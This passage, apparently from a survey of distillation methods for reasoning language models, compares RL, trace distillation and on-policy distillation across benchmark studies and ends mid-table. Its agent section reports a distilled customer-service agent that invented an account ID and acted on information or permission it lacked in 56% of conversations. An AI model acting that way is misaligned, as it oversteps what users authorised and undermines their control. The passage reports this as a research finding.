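RL worked even less well on smaller models. In early experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek found that answers grew longer and more repetitive without getting much better on AIME. It later had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version. DeepSeek chose that model because it predates OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining text could not have included reasoning models' traces. The distilled 7B student, which started from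 a newer base, scored 55.5%.

One objection is that DeepSeek tried only one RL recipe on the 32B model, and recipes matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues tested three public models that other groups had made by applying RL to the same base, and these scored 27.3%, 41.9% and 50.6% on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, is a more serious challenge. It also builds on Qwen2.5-32B and relies on large-scale RL, and Qwen described its performance as comparable to R1's. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025) reported that the model nearly matched R1 on mathematics and coding tests and beat R1's distilled students.

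So a 32B model can gain more from RL than DeepSeek's control did, and more than DeepSeek's students gained from R1's traces. But Qwen started QwQ-32B's RL from a "cold-start" checkpoint, a model already trained on some examples of the desired kind of reasoning, rather than directly from a pretrained model. If a stronger model wrote those examples, QwQ-32B is a case of distillation followed by RL. DeepSeek's result is best read as a comparison at one budget, where training a 32B model on a good teacher's traces improved it more than RL from the base model did, and took much less work. The result does not establish a limit on what RL can achieve. Since RL also improved the 1.5B student after distillation, a developer with enough computing power has good reason to use both.

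### How few traces are enough

DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, but a student model can learn most of the same skill from far fewer. Hu and colleagues collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on the solutions for five passes. They did not filter the solutions, about 15% of which were wrong. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the three RL models. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is harder than AIME.

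| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per AIME 2024 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL (RL) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 1,182 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 57.7 | 10,174 |
| DAPO (RL) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 48.7 | 7,916 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 13,975 |

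DeepSeek's own 32B student, trained on almost 900 times as many samples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond. The first 920 traces therefore gave about 80% of the improvement on AIME and more than 90% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond result is more surprising, because old AIME problems contain no biology or chemistry. The base model must already have had most of the scientific knowledge, and the traces taught it to use that knowledge by working through a question at length. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to finish an answer properly, which base models often fail to do.

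The distilled model's longer answers take more compute to generate. It wrote 12 times as many tokens per AIME problem as the base model, and almost twice as many as the strongest RL model on that test.

Hu and colleagues also looked at how the models wrote. DAPO, the RL model they examined most closely, usually picked an approach at the start and followed it step by step, much like the base model. The distilled model resembled R1, which often doubts a step, goes back or tries another route. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in the distilled model's answers and almost absent from DAPO's. When the researchers blocked those words, the distilled model's scores fell only moderately. It still expressed doubt and changed course in other ways, so it had apparently learned the habit of checking and not just the vocabulary.

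Two other projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, had already reported large improvements from small sets of carefully chosen examples. Both started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained further, probably including RL, so it is harder to tell how much the examples themselves contributed. The study with 920 problems removes that doubt and also suggests that careful selection is not essential. OpenThoughts, another public project, built a much larger collection of traces. The comparison with DeepSeek's student shows that more data can still help, by 11 points on AIME at 32B. A small set may do less for a smaller model, which has less knowledge to draw on, and very small students sometimes gain nothing from a strong teacher's traces.

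### Later students, and where small models stand now

DeepSeek repeated the distillation in May 2025 with an improved teacher, R1-0528, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B base model as the student. DeepSeek reported that the student scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 and the teacher scored 91.4%.

| Test | Teacher (R1-0528) | 8B student | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 94% |
| AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 87% |
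| HMMT 2025 | 79.4 | 61.5 | 77% |

The student trailed its teacher by more on the newer AIME than on AIME 2024, and by still more on HMMT, so a comparison on AIME 2024 alone would understate the gap.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 30 points higher on AIME 2024 than January's 7B student, while the teacher had improved by only 12 points. Most of the progress probably came from the base model. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B already scored 76.0%, and DeepSeek's student, trained from the same base on R1-0528's traces, scored 10 points more. The traces brought no gain on GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek's student scored 61.1% and Alibaba's model scored 62.0%.

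These figures are also less certain than they look. The testing company Artificial Analysis, whose results appear in Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*, gives the same student 65% on AIME, 21 points below DeepSeek's figure, and 63.7% on AIME 2025, 13 points below. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a reasoning score depends on the whole setup, including the prompt, sampling settings and token limit, and that scores from different setups are hard to compare. A small model that needs very long answers could easily lose points under a tighter token limit, though it is not clear that this happened here.

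By late 2026, students much smaller than these had matched the original R1 on two mathematics tests. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) reports a 4B student that scores 97.3% on MATH-500 and 70.3% on AIME 2025. The January 2025 version of R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 97.3% and 70.0%. The 4B model also beat DeepSeek's 32B student on every mathematics and coding test in the comparison. The paper's 1.7B student scored 94.5% on MATH-500, slightly more than DeepSeek's 14B student.

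Better base models again account for part of this. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 55.0% on AIME 2026 before any further training. Alibaba released the model in 2025, so its training data cannot have included that exam. Size still matters for the smallest models. The best 1.5B student in the October study reached only 35.1% on AIME 2025.

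The 2025 scores are now out of date for large models too. AIME no longer separates the strongest models, so a 4B model that matches R1 may still be far behind today's frontier on harder work. Researchers now use larger teachers. *CoTranslator* (2026) distills DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion) into students of 4B to 8B.

### Whether the students can solve new problems

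The students' higher pass@1 could reflect new abilities or only greater reliability, and pass@k with hundreds of attempts helps to tell which.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call pass@1 accuracy and pass@k capability. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ in one attempt, then over $N$ problems

$$ \text{capability}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

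One model can be more accurate than another but less capable. Suppose one model solves each of three problems half the time, and another solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time. The second model is more accurate, at 60% against 50%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the first is almost certain to solve all three, while the second has only a 54% chance of solving the third, so their capabilities are 100% and 85%.

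Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test on models before and after RL. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts.

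Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had reached its correct AIME answers by lucky guessing, which is possible because each answer is only a whole number. They read its reasoning on seven problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one sound solution to five of the other six. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

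Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7B student solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts they tested. They concluded that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from R1 and could solve problems that the base model could not.

Kim and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. In a typical RL setup, a model makes eight attempts at each problem, and if all eight fail, the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem twice in 256 attempts will fail all eight about 94% of the time. The updates then come from easier problems, which can make success on the hard ones even rarer. A teacher's trace supplies a correct solution whether or not the student could have found one.

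They also tested what the traces have to contain, using a 1.5B base model. They had it attempt 7,500 training problems 256 times each and removed every problem it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on up to four correct solutions to each remaining problem, written by the preview version of QwQ-32B. These solutions demonstrated a better way of reasoning but, they argue, added no new knowledge, because the base model could already solve every problem in the training set. They compared this student with DeepSeek's 1.5B student, whose 800,000 training samples probably did contain new mathematics.

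Accuracy rose for both students. The "reasoning-only" student went from 60% to 68% on MATH-500, but as the number of attempts increased, its advantage over the base model shrank and then disappeared. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512. Of 18 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only student never solved seven of them, and DeepSeek's student never solved two.

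Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation improves capability only when it brings new knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish this. DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher, at least 25 times as many samples and probably much harder problems, and any of these could explain its lead. Nobody directly measured what either student knew. The lead on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mathematics and models with 1.5B and 3B parameters.

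The experiment with 920 problems is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Those traces can't have contained much new knowledge, yet the share of HMMT problems that the 32B model solved within eight attempts rose from 10% to 65%. Eight attempts are too few to be conclusive, because the base model might solve as many if given several hundred. It may also be that a 32B model has already stored most of the mathematics it needs and a 1.5B model has not, in which case only the smaller student would need to learn facts as well as the method.

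RL also does more than repeat what a model could already do. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct solutions, and its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct solutions from the RL version of the same model, accuracy reached 74.2%, close to the RL version's own 74.8%. RL had produced better solutions, and ordinary fine-tuning on them passed on nearly all of the benefit.

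*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. It first uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and finally applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. RL training can therefore get past the limit that Yue and colleagues found, though in this case it still used a teacher.

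## Experiments in which the teacher grades the student's own attempts

DeepSeek trained its student models on solutions that their teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, as in RL, and the teacher grades every token. Alibaba's Qwen team found that this improved an 8B model more than RL did, in a tenth of the GPU time. Later experiments showed that it can fail completely, even when the teacher does much better than the student on benchmarks.

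### What copying and RL leave out

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake makes further ones more likely. This is called compounding error, and it is worst in long answers. A student that averages one mistake per 10,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of finishing a 1,000-token answer without a mistake, but only a 37% chance with a 10,000-token answer.

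Song and Zheng trace the problem to older work on machines that learn by imitating an expert. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of the expert's path, the total damage over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon T^2$, because the learner makes about $\epsilon T$ errors that take it off the path and each can spoil all the remaining steps. The damage grows more slowly if the expert also advises the learner in the situations it gets itself into, provided the expert knows how to recover from them.

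RL avoids compounding error because the model trains on its own attempts, but a single score per attempt does not show which step was wrong. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, points out that a teacher's token-by-token scores provide information in proportion to the attempt's length.

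### The algorithm

One round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes several attempts at each problem, and the training program records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes each attempt and calculates its own probability for every one of those tokens, given the text before it. The teacher writes nothing, so it can handle all the tokens in a single forward pass.
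3. The program gives each token $y_t$ a reward, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_S$ the student's:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

4. The student's parameters change so that tokens with positive rewards become more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The next round starts with new attempts from the updated student.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06. The reward is $\ln(0.06/0.6) = \ln 0.1$, or about −2.3. If the student had given the token 0.2 and the teacher 0.4, the reward would be about +0.7. Most of the code is ordinary RL code, and Thinking Machines says adapting it can take a single line.

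The reward measures whether the teacher would have continued the text in the same way, not whether the text is correct. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4B student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The large penalties fell on the tokens that began the phrases where the student went wrong. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because the preceding text made it the obvious continuation.

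### Reverse KL and the need for a competent student

If we average the penalty over the tokens that the student might choose, we get a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_a \pi_S(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(a)}{\pi_T(a)}$$

The reverse KL divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models, so it weights each token by the teacher's probability rather than the student's. Soft-label distillation at a temperature of 1 minimizes forward KL, since the two losses differ only by a constant.

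The choice matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. In the example below, a problem has two good methods and one bad one.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Bad method | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favors student B, which uses both of the teacher's methods but picks the bad one a third of the time, while reverse KL favors student A, which almost never uses geometry but is as reliable as the teacher. Student A is clearly better for a small model that only has to solve the problem.

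The drawback is that the student is rewarded only for tokens it writes. If it gives the teacher's preferred step a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write that step or be rewarded for it. Penalizing other tokens does little to help. Song and Zheng explain that when training lowers one token's probability, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, so a token with a probability near zero stays near zero.

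*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) shows the effect clearly in an experiment with random tables of digits. The tables serve as artificial "facts" that a model can only memorize. The students learned 20 tables and how to look up several in a row, using each result in the next lookup. Some teachers also learned five more tables. Others learned a new skill with the original tables, working out separate branches of a calculation and combining the results.

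After on-policy distillation, students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of problems with branch arrangements that neither teacher nor student had trained on, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teachers with extra facts correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about the new tables. A student can assemble a new procedure from steps it already takes, but it is unlikely to guess an arbitrary fact and be rewarded for it. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, the students learned most of the facts.

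Developers therefore usually begin with trace distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training six small models, from 0.6B to 30B parameters, in two phases. Each student first trains on text from larger Qwen3 models, which gives it basic reasoning skills. It then writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same method for small models that process images.

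### Qwen3's comparison with RL

To compare the second phase with RL, the Qwen team took an 8B model that had finished the first phase and trained it further on mathematics and code with each method. The table gives scores in percent, with pass@64 in brackets.

| | First phase only | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
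| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for R1, RL would cost about $36,000 and distillation $3,600. The distilled model also scored 2 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 7 to 10 points higher on the other tests.

The GPU-hours don't include training the teachers. Qwen used its 32B and 235B models as teachers, and both had been through two stages of RL. A developer without such a teacher would have to train one first, in which case RL on the small model might take less compute.

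The Qwen team also concluded that distillation had extended what the student could solve, because pass@64 rose after distillation and did not change after RL. But the rise was one problem out of 30 on each exam. Tang and Yang cite later studies in which models given many attempts did at least as well before on-policy distillation as after it. So far, the evidence that distillation makes students more reliable is much stronger than the evidence that it gives them new abilities.

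### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with public models and published operation counts. After it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B, the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps.

For comparison, Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% by adding traces would take about 2 million in total, if scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of traces.

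| Way of going from 60% to 70% | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| More traces (extrapolated) | $3.4\times10^{21}$ | $1.5\times10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation | $8.4\times10^{19}$ | $8.2\times10^{19}$ |

On-policy distillation takes $1.66\times10^{20}$ operations in total. If somebody has already published the traces, the alternative costs only the student's training, and the saving is

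$$\frac{1.5\times10^{21}}{1.66\times10^{20}} \approx 9$$

If the developer also has to generate the traces, it is

$$\frac{3.4\times10^{21}+1.5\times10^{21}}{1.66\times10^{20}} \approx 30$$

These ratios cover only the last 10 points. The figures for more traces are about four times those for the first 400,000, so they seem to count only the 1.6 million additional traces. Adding the figures for the first 400,000 to both sides reduces the savings to about 3.4-fold and 4.4-fold, which are still large. A developer starting from a base model should expect savings closer to these.

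The baseline is also a projection, since Thinking Machines did not train on 2 million traces. The true saving would be larger if progress had slowed, and smaller if the traces had been better. The table overstates the compute distillation took, because it uses figures for a 32B teacher when the teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Like Qwen's comparison, it leaves out the compute for the teacher's own RL.

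Another Thinking Machines experiment suggests why that omission matters. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach the original base model, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, Thinking Machines estimated that it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. The two models were the same size, so the saving didn't come from compression. Distillation only has to pass on a strategy that RL has already found by trial and error, so that search is still necessary, though perhaps only once.

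### Equal budgets and cheaper variants

On-policy distillation looks less impressive when the student has had no preparation. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from the raw Qwen3-8B-Base model and compared trace distillation with on-policy distillation, using similar amounts of computation for each. They also tested two shortcuts in which the student writes only the beginning of each attempt (the prefix) and learns from that.

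| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Operations | Hours on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 39.0 | 17.6 | 26.5 | | |
| Traces | 41.7 | 91.3 | 42.2 | 55.4 | $2.2\times10^{20}$ | 57 |
| On-policy, full attempts | 44.2 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 66.5 | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | 148 |
| On-policy, first 2,048 tokens | 39.2 | 87.1 | 40.0 | 61.3 | $1.7\times10^{19}$ | 10 |
| On-policy, growing prefix | 44.0 | 86.9 | 48.3 | 66.1 | $7.5\times10^{19}$ | 53 |

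Full on-policy distillation and training on traces produced about equal results in mathematics. The on-policy student did better on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover subjects outside the main training material, but took more than twice as long to train because it had to keep writing new attempts. Thinking Machines got its much larger saving at a later stage, when its student had already learned most of what traces could teach with little compute. Together, these results support Qwen's order of traces first and on-policy distillation second.

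The shortcuts work because most of the disagreement between student and teacher comes early in an attempt, perhaps because the student is worse at choosing a plan than at carrying it out. Training on only the first 2,048 tokens took less than a tenth of the computation and lost 5 points on AIME. Training on later stretches of similar length worked much worse. But short prefixes damaged a 1.7B student, whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 9.1% before any training to 1.5% with 256-token prefixes. Lengthening the prefix by 256 tokens at each step avoided this and nearly matched full distillation at both student sizes, with about 42% of the computation.

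*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) reduces how long the teacher has to run. Normally it runs throughout training to score the student's fresh attempts. Wu, Han and Cai had the student write all its attempts at the start, had the teacher score them once, and stored the scores. For an 8B student, this cut compute from 120 GPU-hours to 30, and the student scored 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5% for the standard method. Training is then no longer fully on-policy, but the method works because the student changes little during this phase, so its early attempts remain typical of what it writes.

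### When it fails

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, investigated why a good teacher sometimes has no effect. One reason is that the teacher reasons too differently from the student. They trained separate copies of a 1.7B base model with two 4B teachers that had broadly similar scores. One teacher was a base model after RL, and the other was Qwen's own fine-tuned version. The RL-trained teacher produced a better student. Its most likely next tokens overlapped more with its student's from the start, and the other student never caught up.

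A stronger teacher may also fail to help if it has learned from the same material as the student. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model did not improve when its teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which was far better at mathematics but had learned from the same R1 traces. The 1.5B model did improve when its teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of itself trained with more RL, and it closed over 80% of the performance gap between them.

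Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. With the 7B model as its teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from RL, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher than it did. The student fell to almost exactly the same level with the pre-RL 1.5B model, a much weaker teacher, so the 7B model's higher score did not make it a better teacher. This agrees with the hint from the same-family scaling law that a student mainly learns what RL added to its teacher.

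Long attempts can also make training less effective. Li and colleagues capped the attempts at various lengths and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token runs, the instability began at the end of the attempts and spread towards the beginning. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, so the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of a student's attempt, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Some of this decline is to be expected, because a teacher that takes over later has less of the solution left to improve.

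*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) also found that a teacher's advantage could almost disappear partway through a student's attempt. Its remedy is to first train the teacher with RL to finish attempts that the student began. This training lowered one 4B teacher's score on ordinary problems by 6.6 points, yet its student improved. The average gains were positive for all three pairs of models, but one was only 0.8 points, and there were no repeat runs. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) also argues for preparing teachers this way.

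The student's first phase can also cause a mismatch. Wu and colleagues compared students that had the same teacher in both phases with students that switched teachers between phases. These are AIME 2024 scores for an 8B student trained by the standard on-policy method.

| Author of the first-phase traces | Qwen3-32B as grader | QwQ-32B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 66.5 |

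The student that began with Qwen3-32B's traces scored 63.7% before the second phase. It gained 4.8 points when Qwen3-32B remained the teacher, but only 1.1 when the teacher changed to QwQ-32B. Keeping the same teacher was also better in every comparison with a 4B student, by 0.4 to 4.2 points. A few points on AIME amount to about one problem, but every difference favored keeping the same teacher. Thinking Machines used QwQ-32B's traces and a Qwen3 grader, so its result might have been even better with the same teacher in both phases. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has since adopted the rule of using the same teacher throughout.

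A developer can fix some of these problems by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers. When Li and colleagues did this with their 1.7B model, using 200,000 answers from the less compatible teacher, on-policy distillation from that teacher worked much better. This step probably matters most when the teacher comes from another model family. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that the student's text stayed familiar to a teacher built on the same base model throughout training, while models from different families were far apart before training began. Preparation of this kind doesn't help if the teacher has nothing to add.

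### Tool-using agents

*Which Successes Make Good References?* (2026) lists Qwen, Cursor, Z.ai and Kimi among the developers that use on-policy distillation. According to the paper, this method is harder to use on agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. Each action changes the situation for the next one, so two successful runs of the same task may have little in common, and a good next step in one may make no sense in the other.

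Zhang, Miao and colleagues found in *Muted Distillation* (November 2026) that the standard method can also make agents long-winded. They trained a 4B student with a 397B teacher on OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about a large archive of US Treasury bulletins, and on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks.

| Model | OfficeQA Pro | Tokens per task | SpreadsheetBench | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
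| Student before training | 13.2% | 24,400 | 30.9% | 14,800 |
| Teacher's traces | 30.1% | 30,700 | 49.8% | 24,800 |
| RL | 42.4% | 13,300 | 57.7% | 35,300 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 35.0% | 36,000 | 55.5% | 19,500 |
| Muted distillation | 37.7% | 15,600 | 60.3% | 9,100 |
| Teacher | 50.9% | 19,900 | 77.3% | 8,600 |

After standard distillation, the student wrote 48% more on OfficeQA Pro than before, and nearly twice as much as its teacher. The cause seems to be the teacher's reaction to unfamiliar reasoning. When the teacher had to continue the student's partial reasoning, it became about twice as likely to produce words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the student learned to prolong its reasoning too. In the muted version, the teacher scores only the student's visible text and actions, without receiving its reasoning. This more than halved the number of tokens and slightly improved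 accuracy.

RL beat standard distillation on both tests, the opposite of Qwen's result, and beat the muted version on OfficeQA Pro. The table does not include training compute, so RL may have used far more. Still, the advantage Qwen found for distillation in mathematics does not necessarily carry over to agents.

Distillation on one kind of agent task can also sharply reduce performance on another. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, trained a 4B model on simulated household chores and then tested it on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. Its score fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. An agent in a household simulation learns everything it needs by acting, but a customer-service agent often has to wait for an answer. The distilled model would ask for the customer's user ID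 and, in the same turn, look up an account with a made-up ID copied from the tool's instructions. In 56% of conversations it acted on information or permission that it did not yet have. Its teacher almost never did this and scored 46.0% on the same test, so the student did not simply copy the behavior from its teacher.

Training on one task does not always harm performance on others. Training the same model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter raised its τ²-bench score to 51.0% and its score on household chores from 12.9% to 40.2%. Kong and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from training on household chores by ignoring the 5% of tokens that the teacher's RL had favored least. This raised the τ²-bench score from 11.5% to 29.9%, still well below the model's starting score, and the student learned somewhat less about chores. Adding customer-service tasks to the training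 worked better, bringing the τ²-bench score to 68.9%.

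## Experiments on what small students fail to learn

A student can come close to its teacher on mathematics tests and still be much worse at other things. In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims and found that the students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style.

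### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online, and fine-tuned student models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of them. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of a student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the students scored no higher than before fine-tuning, and sometimes lower.

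The raters seem to have judged style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. Almost all of the student's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%.

The researchers also tried a narrower kind of imitation. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate students on them. The table gives scores in percent. ChatGPT scored 31%.

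| Student | Before training | After general conversations | After similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both students worse at recalling facts, while the narrow training closed more than half of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues argued that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that training it to repeat facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. Using a larger base model raised scores far more than adding ChatGPT text to the training data did.

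Less than two years later, DeepSeek's students did much better. R1's traces contained long reasoning, while the ChatGPT conversations mostly contained finished answers. The base models were also stronger. Three quarters of DeepSeek's training samples were mathematics and code, the subjects of most of the tests, so its experiment was more like the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than the broad imitation that failed.

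DeepSeek also kept only correct solutions, but this probably mattered less. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions with wrong answers and then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 after training on correct solutions. The student seems to have learned how to work through a problem without memorizing the mistakes. This fits Hu and colleagues' success with unfiltered traces.

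Students can still get facts wrong. In Tang and Yang's experiment with tables of digits, a student distilled on-policy followed the lookup procedure perfectly but retrieved wrong entries, such as 0135 instead of 8135. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a model answered more of 1,273 medical exam questions correctly after distillation, but the share of its reasoning steps that an automated judge flagged as wrong rose by an average of 16 percentage points. The judge flagged only 17.3% of the teacher's steps. Anyone who plans to rely on a student's explanations should therefore test them separately from its answers.

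### Traces that small students cannot use

Very small students often learn more from short solutions than from long reasoning traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models of 0.5B to 70B parameters on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used long traces from a reasoning model (QwQ-32B-Preview) and short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. Another compared ordinary 72B and 3B models as teachers. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

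| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long traces worked worse than short ones for students up to 3B and better for students from 7B. For the Llama students, the change came between 3B and 8B. The teacher's size mattered less for the small students. The 3B teacher was clearly better only for the 0.5B student, consistent with the modest capacity gap found in pretraining.

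Lack of mathematical knowledge may be part of the cause, because a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than the general 1.5B model. The amount of data may also matter. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had about 100 times as many samples, learned a lot from long traces, though it also started from a mathematics model.

To remedy this, Li, Yue and colleagues propose mixing one long trace with every four short solutions. This brought the 3B student to 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short solutions alone. The improvement is less solid than it looks, because more than half of it comes from three more problems solved on a single 40-problem test.

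In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly which teacher to use. Each of 11 reasoning models wrote a solution to each of 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained each of five base models separately on each teacher's solutions. They repeated everything three times with new solutions. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the teacher-student pairs.

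| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama 8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
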